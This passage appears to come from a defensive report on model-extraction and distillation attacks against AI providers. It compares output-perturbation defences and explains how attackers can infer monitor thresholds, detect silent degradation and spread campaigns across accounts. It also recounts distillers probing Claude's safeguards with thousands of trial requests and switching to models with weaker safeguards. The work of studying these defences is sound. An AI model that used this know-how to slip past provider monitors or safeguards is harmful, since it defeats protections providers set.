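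The order stops answers from changing as the list grows. If the service always returned the nearest reference, a client who repeated a query might see the answer change and learn that the original answer lay between two references. Tang and colleagues tested this weaker design on a classifier of 256 kinds of objects, sending 50,000 queries twice. The answer changed for 2,335 of them, and averaging the two answers reduced the attacker's average error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193.

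They then compared defences against seven ways of using the answers, including training on them unchanged, keeping only the top label and using several methods to recover the original answers. The attacker had 50,000 photographs in the main tests. Except for adaptive misinformation and hard labels, the defences had a maximum distance of about 1. The table shows results for the same 256-class service, which was 85.7% accurate without a defence.

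| Defence | Clone trained on answers as received | Clone from the most effective attack | Highest agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| Hard labels only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
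| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% | 79.1% |

Prediction poisoning lowered the clone's accuracy by almost 17 points, but by only 0.2 points when the attacker repaired the answers. On the bird classifier, it lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 49.9%, and repair brought it back to 71.2%. ModelGuard-W, a variant designed for attackers who don't repair the answers, had the best result against them but one of the largest declines when the answers were repaired. ModelGuard-S lost much less of its effect because many original answers lead to the same reference, so the attacker can't tell which one the model gave.

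The most effective recovery method had an unrealistic advantage. To limit computation, Tang and colleagues had it use candidate answers close to the true originals, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They spread the candidates out to reduce this advantage. Prediction poisoning also failed against a recovery method without the advantage, which raised the clone's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%. That method didn't help against ModelGuard-W, although keeping only the top labels raised the clone's accuracy from 56.0% to 72.5%.

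ModelGuard-S gives about the same protection as returning hard labels, but it leaves honest customers some useful probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested whether those probabilities could still separate images the classifier was built for from unrelated ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a relevant image gets a higher confidence than an unrelated one. AUROC stayed at 0.8 or above when ε was at most 0.75. Hard labels give 0.5, no better than guessing, because every answer has the same confidence. ModelGuard-S also adds little time to each query.

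### The hard-label limit

If a defence never changes the top label, distorting the other probabilities cannot hurt an attacker who trains on that label alone. Tang and colleagues' results show how good that attacker's clone can be.

| Classifier | Trained on full, unaltered probabilities | Trained on top labels only | Most effective attack on ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of objects | 83.0% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
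| 200 kinds of bird | 71.3% | 49.1% | 55.6% |
| 100 kinds of objects | 66.0% | 55.5% | 59.7% |
| Ten kinds of objects | 87.3% | 83.5% | 85.4% |

When the model classifies ten kinds of objects, a label-preserving defence can lower the accuracy of a clone trained on the top labels by at most about four percentage points. The loss can be larger with 200 kinds of bird, probably because the full probabilities contain more information about which classes look alike. The attacker can recover some of this accuracy with extra queries. In the 256-class test, sending three altered versions of each photograph and averaging the labels raised the clone's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8%.

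Orekondy and colleagues had already encountered this limit. They tested a variant of prediction poisoning that preserved the top label, and an attacker who used only that label recovered up to 100% of the clone's original performance. When they let the defence change the label, the same attacker's clone was nine points less accurate than with no defence. Gradient redirection may also change labels. At low distortion, attackers who kept only the top label did worse against it than those who used the full output, but their clones lost less performance as the distortion grew.

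Directly changing labels harms honest customers, so many services can't do it for everyone. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested two milder defences on services that return only labels. One altered the input slightly before classifying it, and the other took account of the region around the input. In most cases the clone's performance fell by no more than 1%.

### What changes when only flagged clients get false answers

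Most of these tests assume that every client receives the altered answers, so the answers have to remain useful. Altering answers only for flagged clients removes much of that restriction, because few honest clients are affected. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest clients and all clients send the same number of queries, even giving flagged clients only wrong labels would lower the average accuracy for honest clients by about 0.1 percentage points.

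This extra room matters because Tang and colleagues found that most of the earlier defences began to work against the best recovery method only at distances of around 1.5 or more. A provider that can also change the top label is no longer bound by the hard-label limit, and may not need an elaborate method. A random label has no mutual information with the original answer, so it is ideal by ModelGuard's measure and leaves the attacker nothing to recover. A label that is always wrong is slightly worse, since it rules out one class. Consistent with this, D-ADD's random labels reduced most clones to chance accuracy.

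A flag can also make the subtler methods work better. Mazeika and colleagues got more protection when they trained their stand-in model on the attacker's queries, which a provider couldn't identify without a monitor. Their experiments assumed that the provider had all of those queries before the attacker trained a clone, but a provider that flags an account after 100 queries has only those 100 at that point. *Model-Guardian* (2025) adapts its false answers to the client's query record, but it was designed for services that return full probabilities and attackers who use synthetic images.

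The image results don't apply directly to a flagged account, because the attacker also has correct answers from before the account was flagged and from accounts the monitor missed. A test of a defence triggered by a flag therefore has to start with the first query and include the monitor's mistakes. The tests of prediction poisoning, gradient redirection, the transition matrix and ModelGuard-S apply the defence throughout the attack, so they don't do this.

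Large distortions are also easier to find and discard, which would make them no more effective than refusals. Random labels may be hard to spot one at a time, but a client would notice random text from a language model. Even plausible text can be checked when the task has a verifiable result. *DistillGuard* points out that an attacker could use outside solvers or software tests to find and discard poisoned answers.

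## What each response tells the attacker about the alarm

An attacker who discovers that their account has been flagged can discard the answers they received after the flag and continue from another account. If they also work out what triggered the monitor, the next account will probably last longer. The provider's response can reveal that a flag exists, when the monitor raised it, which query or account caused it, and where the threshold lies. Knowing the threshold helps an attacker most, because they can keep every later account below it.

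| Response | That a flag exists | When the monitor raised it | What caused it | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Obvious at once | Exactly | The request, and often the policy it broke | A new clue with every request |
| Instant ban | Obvious at once | To within a few requests | The account and, by inference, its latest requests | One clue for each account lost |
| Delayed ban | Obvious in the end | Only roughly | The account, with days or weeks of traffic as possible causes | Very little |
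| Rate limit | Obvious, unless everyone has the same limit | When the limit tightens | The account's recent traffic | Some, especially if the limit follows the score |
| Rising noise | Clear only to a client that measures its errors | Gradually | The account's whole history | The error rate follows the score |
| Silent degradation | Clear only to a client that checks the answers | Roughly, after enough checks | The account, or one kind of query | Little while the client is unsure |

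### Refusals, bans and limits

A refusal tells the attacker the most because it attaches a verdict to a particular request. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised its API would give a reason whenever its safeguard against building rival models flagged a request. Anthropic's developer documentation now lists one refusal category for that safeguard and another for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic advises customers who receive the second kind of refusal to reword the request and ask for a short explanation instead. An honest developer whose template happened to ask for the reasoning needs this advice, but a distiller who gets the same refusal also learns which check it failed.

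An attacker could still learn something about the reason for a refusal if Anthropic hid the category. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output in only three categories (biology, rival models and internal reasoning), so a charge for an empty answer would narrow the cause to those three. The delay before the first word also gives the attacker information, because when a second model takes over a refused request, the delay includes the time the first model spent on it.

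If a customer uses automatic fallback and a conversation moves to a substitute model, later requests in it usually go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that its classifier would predictably refuse, but it also reduces the leak because the client doesn't learn whether the classifier would have refused each new request.

The clearest field evidence that attackers learn from which requests are rejected comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get past the defences around Claude's reasoning. The defences rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. At the 0.2% success rate that OpenAI measured against GPT-6.2 Astra, 12,000 attempts would produce about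 24 successes.

Vaguer refusals would not have prevented this, because the laboratory could tell that an attempt had worked from the reasoning it received. But a trial on this scale is easy to notice. An honest developer with a badly worded template might get dozens of refusals of the same kind, but is unlikely to get thousands for requests that each use a different technique. A provider that notices the trial can also study the requests that got through, and may be able to block similar ones before the larger campaign begins.

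Frequent verdicts also make a threshold easier to find. In the simplest case, where the monitor's score depends on one quantity, each verdict can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so ten verdicts can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If the only verdict is a ban, the attacker may lose up to ten accounts to learn as much. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that refusals and bans can reveal enough about a stateful monitor to help an attacker stay below its threshold, although they studied attempts to fool classifiers rather than copy them.

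If a service's response follows the monitor's score in real time, an attacker can tell both when the alarm starts and when it stops. PRADA's flag can lapse when a client's traffic changes, so a service that slowed clients only while they were flagged would show them which change had cleared the flag. Keeping the slowdown in place for a fixed period would hide this, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also wait longer for normal service.

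Calibrated proof of work has a similar weakness. The provider has to keep secret its estimates of how much each client's queries reveal about the model, but a client can estimate how far its use exceeds the norm by counting the leading zeros that each puzzle requires in the hash.

### How many checks reveal degraded answers

A client can detect silent degradation by asking enough questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose normal answers are right with probability *a* and degraded answers are right with probability *b*. After each answer, the client can update a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its results under degraded service divided by their probability under normal service. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by *b*/*a*, and a wrong one multiplies it by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). With *a* at 95% and *b* at 55%, these factors are about 0.58 and 9.

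If the answers really are degraded, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises with each check by an average of

KL(*b*, *a*) = *b* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *b*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two probabilities. The client can stop when the ratio reaches 1/*d*, because an account with normal service has at most a probability *d* of ever reaching that level. The average number of checks is therefore about

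*n* ≈ ln(1/*d*) / KL(*b*, *a*)

Suppose normal answers are 95% accurate and degraded answers are 55% accurate (*b*). The divergence is then 0.688. For a 1% risk of error, ln(1/*d*) is 4.61, so the client needs about 4.61 / 0.688, or 7, checks. The table gives the results for other levels of damage at the same normal accuracy.

| Accuracy of degraded answers | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (random labels, ten classes) | about 2 |
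| 55% | about 7 |
| 80% | about 33 |
| 90% | about 220 |
| 93% | about 1,200 |
| 94% | about 4,600 |

Halving a small loss of accuracy nearly quadruples the number of checks a client needs. The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that the client knows *a* and *b*. A real client would have to estimate *a* and *b*, and would need more checks.

The same calculation applies to noise that rises with the monitor's score. In Yan and colleagues' illustration, the boundary layer keeps 84% of the labels near the boundary for a new client and 79% for one that has reached half the tolerable leakage. An attacker needs about 530 checks near the boundary to distinguish the two. At 99% of the tolerable leakage, the layer keeps 61% of the labels, and about 30 checks are enough. The clients that the provider suspects most can therefore notice the noise most easily.

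### Why harmful answers are hard to hide

Degradation that takes thousands of checks to notice usually does little harm to a clone. When Mazeika and colleagues' random errors lowered the service's accuracy by one percentage point, the clone lost only 0.8 points. D-ADD's random labels ruined most clones, but a client with two or three known answers could detect them. Antidistillation sampling falls between these extremes. If the teacher was originally 95% accurate on school maths problems, a client could notice a 20% drop after about 20 problems, and thousands are available with published answers.

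The noise transition matrix is also subject to this trade-off, although it can make a clone much worse while lowering the service's accuracy by only about one point. Most of its effect is on the probabilities, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the example with three speed limits, it cut the probability of the top class from 80% to 38%, and a client that knew the classifier's usual confidence would see the difference in a few answers.

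Odd wording, a change in length or a program that doesn't run can similarly reveal that text has been altered. The quality checks described by the NSA, CISA and FBI could catch these signs.

A client who knows few of the answers may not notice degradation. Extractors send queries largely because they lack the answers, and checking legal advice or an essay may require an expert. A client with 100 labelled images could typically detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to about 87%, but would often miss a smaller one. Distillers who collect programming or mathematics answers can check far more of them.

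The provider can also degrade its answers only on rare inputs. Suppose accuracy falls to 55% on 1% of inputs, such as signs in fog. Overall accuracy then falls from 95% to 94.6%, and a client would need to check about 28,000 random images to detect the drop, or about 7 if it knew to test foggy signs. The clone's average accuracy would hardly fall either, so this helps only if the rare inputs are the ones the provider most wants to protect.

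Adaptive misinformation uses the same idea more effectively because it gives false answers to inputs that are rare among honest customers but common among an extractor's queries. An extractor that checks the service with its few genuine images gets mostly correct answers. The false answers go to unfamiliar images, for which the extractor usually has no correct labels to compare them with.

Customers who worry that a seller is secretly substituting a cheaper language model face the same detection problem as the attacker. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes an audit, describes substitution on a small share of requests as the hard case, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that randomly mixing genuine and substituted answers can obscure the evidence. But mixing also reduces the harm. If a tenth of the answers are 55% accurate and the rest are 95% accurate, the average is 91%, and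 noticing the drop takes about 330 checks, compared with 7 if every answer were 55% accurate.

A provider might also recognise the checks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest seller could spot unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. A provider that degraded a flagged client's answers could still answer well-known test problems correctly, although this would not work on problems the client wrote itself. The paper focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for comparison. A distiller has no copy of Claude or GPT, so it has to judge the answers by their quality or compare those given to different accounts.

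A client can also notice that something is wrong without knowing the cause. *API-TAIL* caps false alarms at 10% for every honest seller it tests, because sellers can run the same model in different ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that a busy service may move requests to another version of a model to balance the load. A client could therefore mistake a response to a flag for an ordinary technical change.

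Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes secret handicaps for verified cheaters in the online game, such as taking away their weapons or making honest opponents invisible to them. Windows Central's *Team RICOCHET releases progress update in the fight against cheaters* reports that some of these players complained on Twitter that the game was broken, not realising they were exposing themselves as cheaters.

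Such handicaps can also affect other people. The game's developers withdrew one that slowed cheaters and scrambled their controls because it distracted honest players who encountered the cheaters. Degraded language-model answers could also reach bystanders. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's responses. Degrading those responses would have misled people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, and their complaints might have alerted Moonshot.

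### Delayed and batched bans

Instead of hiding the quality of its answers, a provider can hide what led to a ban by delaying it. If the ban comes seconds after a request, the attacker will probably suspect that request. If an account sends 857 requests a day, the average at Alibaba's peak, and the ban comes at a random time within the week after the request that triggered it, the attacker may have thousands of requests to consider. The delay has to vary, because an attacker who knew that bans always came after three days could count back to the request responsible.

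Riot Games deliberately delays bans for cheating in *League of Legends* because bans show the developers who sell cheating software that Riot can detect it. The developers then update the software, and Riot needs longer to detect the new version, so banning faster speeds up the updates. An anti-cheat developer at Riot, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev* (2024), reported that cheaters used to play more than 45 games before a ban. A new anti-cheat system cut this to fewer than ten, and most of the remaining delay is deliberate. By then, about one ranked game in 200 had a cheater who used purchased cheating software, the lowest rate in nearly four years, though Riot credits much of the drop to features that prevent cheating.

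*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) divides an attack into four phases: it runs undetected, the defender prepares a response, the response works, and the attacker adapts. The defender wants to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two. Obscuring the response lengthens the third phase, so Facebook let suspected phishing accounts see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else. This works because a phisher can't see the victim's inbox. An extractor receives the service's answers directly, so the provider has fewer ways to hide its response.

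Delay also gives the extractor more time to collect answers. Let *D* be the number of days a campaign runs before the provider detects its method, and *M* the number of days the operator then needs to find another that works. With immediate bans, the campaign collects answers on *D* of every *D* + *M* days. If the provider waits *w* more days before banning, the campaign collects on *D* + *w* days in each cycle, so waiting lowers its share of productive days only if it adds more than

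*wM* / *D*

days to the operator's recovery. If detection takes four days and recovery takes two, a one-day wait has to lengthen the recovery by more than half a day. If detection takes two hours, it has to lengthen it by more than 24 days.

Delay is therefore hard to justify for a provider that detects campaigns quickly, unless it also makes the next method easier to detect, as Riot believes it does. It's also a poor choice for a small classifier like the digit reader, because an attacker can copy most of it with a hundred queries. But for a campaign on Alibaba's scale, waiting one day at the peak would give up only about 2% of the total.

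Stein and colleagues favor acting early, even on weaker evidence. They prefer a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Phishing can grow this fast because each stolen account helps steal others. An extraction campaign grows only as fast as its operator can get accounts, so waiting is less dangerous, but the provider still can't recover what the campaign collects in the meantime.

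*Call of Duty*'s developers keep verified cheaters in the game to gather data on their software, and ban them afterwards. Handicapping the cheaters in the meantime limits the harm they do before the ban. An AI provider could similarly lower a campaign's usage limits or degrade its answers until the ban. Either measure might alert the campaign's operator, and degrading the answers needs strong evidence.

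Closing many accounts at once hides which of them the provider found first. Providers usually do this when acting against whole organisations, but the operator can still learn from the accounts that survive. If it loses 4,800 of its 5,000 accounts in one day, it can look for what the remaining 200 have in common. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts and the second kept working, Alibaba could infer that the second pool was safer, at least for the moment. Batching together accounts from several unrelated operators would not prevent this, because each operator can still see which of its own accounts survived.

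### Uniform messages, timing and consistent answers

A provider can send every blocked client the same uninformative message. Valve, which runs the Steam game shop, does this with its anti-cheat bans. Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned* says that Valve keeps detailed records of each ban but won't tell players which software it detected, since this would only help cheat developers. The bans are permanent and players can't appeal. Valve says it investigates incorrect bans and removes them automatically, so a wrongly banned player has to rely on Valve to find the mistake.

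If an AI company copied this policy, debugging would be very difficult because developers whose requests failed would not know whether to reword them, wait for an overloaded server or dispute a flag. Anthropic instead asks developers whose reworded requests still fail to contact support with the request's ID. A company could compromise by showing the public a general message and giving the specific reason to customers who had verified their identity, though an attacker could use a shell company to qualify.

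Openly warning offenders can also deter some of them. When *Call of Duty* began detecting and warning players who used forbidden hardware, use of the hardware fell by 59% within two weeks. Of those players, 57% did not use such a device again, while 43% tried to get round the policy. Clear warnings might likewise stop a small company that didn't know a provider's rules on distillation, but they are unlikely to stop a laboratory that has already bought thousands of accounts.

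Uniform wording won't hide the alarm if flagged requests take longer, for example because a second model answers them. The provider can add a random delay to all answers, but the client can average it out over many requests. If the delay has a standard deviation of two seconds, the average over 100 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.2 seconds, so an extra half-second would probably still show. Returning every answer after the same fixed time would hide the difference completely, but honest customers would always wait as long as the slowest case.

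A client can also detect a flag by repeating queries. If the road-sign service labelled an image 50 yesterday and labels it 80 today, the client can tell that something has changed. A provider can avoid this by storing its answers, as the boundary layer does, and repeating them after the flag, which gives the client no new information. This suits classifiers better than language models, whose wording normally varies, so a word-for-word repetition would look odd. The provider of a language model would instead have to keep the facts and quality of its answers the same.

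Storing answers doesn't hide the alarm from an attacker who compares a flagged account with an unflagged one. As with privacy noise, sharing the stored answers across accounts would give wrong labels to honest customers.

### Decoys that honest users never see

*Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), from the web security company Cloudflare, explains that blocking crawlers that copy web pages to train AI models alerts their operators, who then change their approach. On participating sites, Cloudflare instead gives suspected crawlers, and no other visitors, links to a maze of AI-generated pages. The links are invisible to people. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, so they waste the crawler's time without spreading false information.

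The maze also produces new evidence. Cloudflare reasons that no person would follow four links into such nonsense, so a visitor that does is very likely to be a bot. Cloudflare then uses the visit to improve its detection. Similarly, *Call of Duty* can secretly place a fake opponent near a suspected player, visible only to that player's cheating software. A player who reacts to it reveals that he is cheating. A mistaken suspicion does little harm in either case because an honest person never sees the decoy.

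Decoy pages for crawlers have no close equivalent in model extraction. A crawler takes whatever pages it finds, but a distiller asks a particular question and would notice if the answer were about something else. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also read the decoy, since it arrives where a real answer would. The nearest substitute is a hidden mark in otherwise useful answers, like the one *CREDIT* adds so that an owner can later identify copies. Such a mark can provide evidence against the distiller with little effect on honest customers, but the clone still learns from the answers.

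Decoys also lose value as attackers learn to recognise them. Cloudflare says crawlers now look for the simple invisible links that older traps used, and admits that its own generated pages don't yet match the structure of every site.

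## How responses change what attackers do next

An attacker who loses an account can open another, switch to a different model or buy answers that somebody else collected. The choice depends on what each option costs and how good its data is. A response can therefore completely stop extraction through one account and still achieve little if the attacker's next best source is almost as good.

### The attacker's payoff

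An extraction campaign is worth the value of its usable answers, minus what the attacker spends and loses in getting them:

payoff = usable data − queries − accounts − quality checks − spoiled training

The value of usable data is how much it improves the clone. Spoiled training is the harm from bad answers the attacker fails to remove, including wasted computing time and a worse clone.

Refusals and bans reduce the attacker's usable data, and bans also make it pay for new accounts. Puzzles and charges for refused requests make each query more expensive. A rate limit forces the attacker to either buy more accounts or wait while newer models make the data less valuable. False answers also reduce the usable data. If the attacker notices them, it has to pay for quality checks. Otherwise, they harm its training.

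The following figures are invented. A company wants 1,000,000 answers, each worth $1 if usable. Each query costs 20 cents, and the 4,000 accounts the company needs cost $20,000 in total. The provider responds after the company has collected 400,000 usable answers.

- After a ban, the company stops.
- If it doesn't notice degradation, it pays for the other 600,000 answers. They are worthless, and training on them does $300,000 of damage.
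- If it notices, it stops after 50,000 bad answers and checks all 450,000 at 10 cents each to find and remove them.

| Response | Usable data | Queries | Accounts | Checks | Spoiled training | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | – | – | $780,000 |
| Ban | $400,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | – | – | $300,000 |
| Unnoticed degradation | $400,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | – | $300,000 | −$120,000 |
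| Noticed degradation | $400,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | – | $245,000 |

Unnoticed degradation turns the campaign into a loss. Once the company notices, it ends up only $55,000 worse off than after a ban.

The ban looks effective mainly because the company gives up. If it instead spends $20,000 on new accounts and collects the other 600,000 answers, its payoff recovers to $760,000. If the company notices that its answers are being degraded, it can do the same, but its payoff is $645,000 if it checks every new answer. Distrusting the answers therefore costs this company more than replacing its accounts.

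Degradation can also be too mild to be worth using. If the altered answers kept half their value and did no other harm, the company would make $480,000, more than if a ban stopped it. At these prices, a query costs a fifth of what a good answer is worth, so the company would prefer altered answers to none as long as they kept more than a fifth of their value. This could happen with language models, since Javaheri and colleagues' student models still benefited from mildly altered traces after reinforcement learning.

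### Paying to check honest answers

A distiller that believes a provider sometimes returns false answers doesn't know which ones are false, so it may check them all. In the example, checking 1,000,000 answers costs $100,000. If the checks also wrongly reject 5% of good answers, the distiller loses another $50,000 worth of data. Its payoff falls from $780,000 to $630,000, even if the provider never altered an answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI have publicly advised altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That advice could have this effect on anyone distilling from a US provider, whether or not the provider follows it.

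In the example, each bad answer does 50 cents of damage and each check costs 10 cents, so checking every answer saves the company money only if more than one in five is false. Below that rate, accepting the bad data costs the company less.

An attacker can also check a sample of the answers. If degradation affects everything an account receives and is severe enough for about seven checks to reveal it, testing all 4,000 accounts once would take 28,000 checks and cost $2,800. Testing them ten times during the campaign would cost $28,000, still much less than checking every answer. Sampling works less well if only a few answers are false.

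Distillers may already be doing much of the work needed to detect false answers. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June 2026, most of which cleaned outputs that Zhipu had already distilled. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter its training data. Anthropic doesn't say that Zhipu was looking for deliberately false answers, but a company that already grades its data could add a test for them with little extra effort.

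Attackers can grade one provider's answers with another provider's model. In a later campaign, Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to evaluate answers from another US company's model. Such a check could catch answers that the first provider had altered, but grading on this scale produces traffic that the second provider can monitor for.

### A mathematical model of the contest

Xian and colleagues modelled how the attacker's queries and the provider's alterations affect each other. Let *X* be the queries, *g* the provider's way of altering the answers, *f* the original model and *c* a clone trained on the altered answers. L measures how far the clone's answers are from the original's on new inputs. The contest is then

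min over *X*, max over *g*, min over *c*: E[L(*f*(*x*), *c*(*x*))]

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The attacker trains the best clone it can from the answers it receives. The provider alters its answers to make even this clone as bad as possible. The attacker expects this and picks the queries for which the alteration does the least harm.

Xian and colleagues describe each pairing of an attack and a defence by the share of answers that stay correct for customers and the share of inputs on which the clone's output matches the original's. In one of their examples, these shares are 86% and 92%. In another, with different queries and a different alteration, they are 98% and 90%. The provider should prefer the second, which lowers accuracy for customers by 2 points and the clone's match rate by 10, while the first lowers them by 14 and 8. The boundary noise discussed earlier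 lowers both equally, so it sits at the break-even point between defences that hurt the attacker more and those that hurt customers more.

The full problem is very hard to solve, so Xian and colleagues let the provider choose only from a fixed list of alterations, 48 in one experiment. On images of handwritten 2s and 8s, the attacker using optimised queries gained more than the provider in almost every pairing. Xian and colleagues think this result is reasonable because they set up the problem from the attacker's side. The provider's best alteration also kept changing as the queries improved, which suggests that sticking to one alteration makes the attacker's task easier.

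The framework covers only the part of the payoff that comes from the quality of the data and of the clone trained on it. Every customer gets the same altered outputs, so the framework leaves out monitoring, flagging and mistaken bans. Queries are free and fixed in number, and the attacker has no accounts to lose. The attacker also can't switch providers, so its worst outcome is a poor clone of this model, whereas a real distiller can stop and copy a different one.

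### Moving to another model or supplier

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a distiller, Zhipu, switching models in response to safeguards. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. Its researchers built practice challenges from public collections of software flaws and tried to get Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to solve them. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse made this so unproductive that Zhipu's employees gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

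The case shows that blocking can make a model unattractive to copy, at least for one purpose. It is weaker evidence about responses to extraction in general, because the safeguards that stopped Zhipu were meant to prevent cyberattacks. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that another company, Moonshot, did extract significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

A provider can also do less damage to an attacker's payoff if the attacker can switch to another provider's model. Suppose a ban permanently shuts out the company in the earlier example after 400,000 answers, but a rival's answers are worth 80 cents each and cost the same to collect. If the company spends $20,000 on new accounts with the rival, it can collect its other 600,000 answers there and make $640,000 in total, only 18% less than it would have made without the ban. The ban still benefits the provider that imposed it, but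 it shifts the rest of the extraction to the rival.

Distillers can make such a move quickly. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax did this to get a better model, but a distiller could presumably move as quickly to escape a block.

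MiniMax also has a way to get data that relies less on its own queries. The proxy service that Anthropic says it runs through a shell company sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' exchanges with the US models. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since a reseller might also specialise in US models because Chinese customers can't easily get them elsewhere. If Anthropic is right, the users supply genuine, varied questions and help pay for the answers, and MiniMax could even make money from the queries. Degraded answers would mislead the service's users first, as they would have misled Moonshot's customers.

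SenseTime buys recorded exchanges, so it does not pay for queries or accounts itself; the vendor's users have already paid for them. Bans can still affect such a buyer by making recordings scarcer and more expensive. False answers could also affect the buyer, who may find them harder to recognise than a client would, because the buyer has only a transcript and cannot ask the model again.

Only Zhipu's move is a clear reaction to a defence. Anthropic does not say that earlier bans led MiniMax to create its proxy service or SenseTime to turn to data vendors. The two companies may simply have found these routes cheaper.

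All three accounts rest on Anthropic's own attributions. Anthropic says it has high confidence in them, but it has not published the records outsiders would need to check them. It also has a commercial interest in presenting its competitors as copyists and its newest model as hard to copy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a separate accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot, which makes the general pattern more credible but does not confirm Anthropic's claims about Zhipu, MiniMax or SenseTime.

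MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's February accusations, according to Babu. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls similar accusations from Washington groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, says that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promises countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies. The spokesperson does not address the allegation that companies used fraudulent accounts for distillation. The statement came on 9 September, a day before Anthropic published its report, so it does not cover the shell company or the purchased transcripts.

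### Campaigns divided among many clients

An attacker can also stay with the same provider and spread its queries across so many clients that none attracts attention. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested how this affects PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, on a classifier of handwritten digits. Each test used 2,500 attack queries. The table gives precision, the share of flagged queries that belonged to the attack, and recall, the share of attack queries that were flagged.

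| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients, each judged alone | – | 0% |
| 400 clients, judged together | 100% | 83.1% |
| 400 clients, judged together, attack mixed with ordinary queries | about 1% | 99.3% |

PRADA detected nothing when the attack came from 400 clients, because none of them sent enough queries for it to begin its test. Pooling the queries from all clients made the attack detectable again, and the monitor did better than it had against a single client. But once ordinary queries outnumbered attack queries by 99 to one, about 99 out of 100 of the pooled monitor's alarms were false.

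In that last test, attack queries made up 1% of the traffic and 1% of the flagged queries. The monitor therefore did no better than one that flagged everything. Schwarzer and colleagues describe the attacker mixing in ordinary queries deliberately, but on a busy service honest customers would fill the pool with such queries anyway. Simple pooling would probably fail there even if the attacker didn't try to disguise its traffic.

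The experiment covers one detector from 2018 and one simple classifier. A monitor that examines the content of queries, instead of the distances between them, might work better on a mixed pool. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend related research on monitors that estimate how much information the queries extract from the model as a whole, regardless of who sends them.

For responses tied to an account, the result is more damaging than an ordinary loss of accuracy, because even the harshest response can't affect an account that the monitor never flags. An alarm for the whole pool doesn't help either, because it suggests that somebody is copying the model but doesn't identify the client. Acting on each flagged query with a 1% chance of being right would fall far short of even the 20% that justified a rate limit in the earlier example.

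A provider in this position can still respond to the pooled alarm by looking for links between accounts. Otherwise it has to rely on defences that don't need to identify the client, such as request classifiers, adaptive misinformation and protections that apply to everyone.

### Sharing warnings between providers

Attackers can split a campaign across AI companies as well as accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that both DeepSeek and Moonshot copied. If one provider banned DeepSeek or Moonshot, the banned company could send more queries to the other providers it already uses instead of having to find a new one.

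Sharing warnings could make that harder. Suppose a distiller uses three providers, each with an independent 50% chance of detecting it. If they act separately, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one misses the campaign and keeps supplying answers. If one provider's detection always let the others find the campaign too, the distiller would keep a source only if all three missed it, a 12.5% chance. Real warnings would help less, because a distiller can use different accounts, payment details and proxies with each provider.

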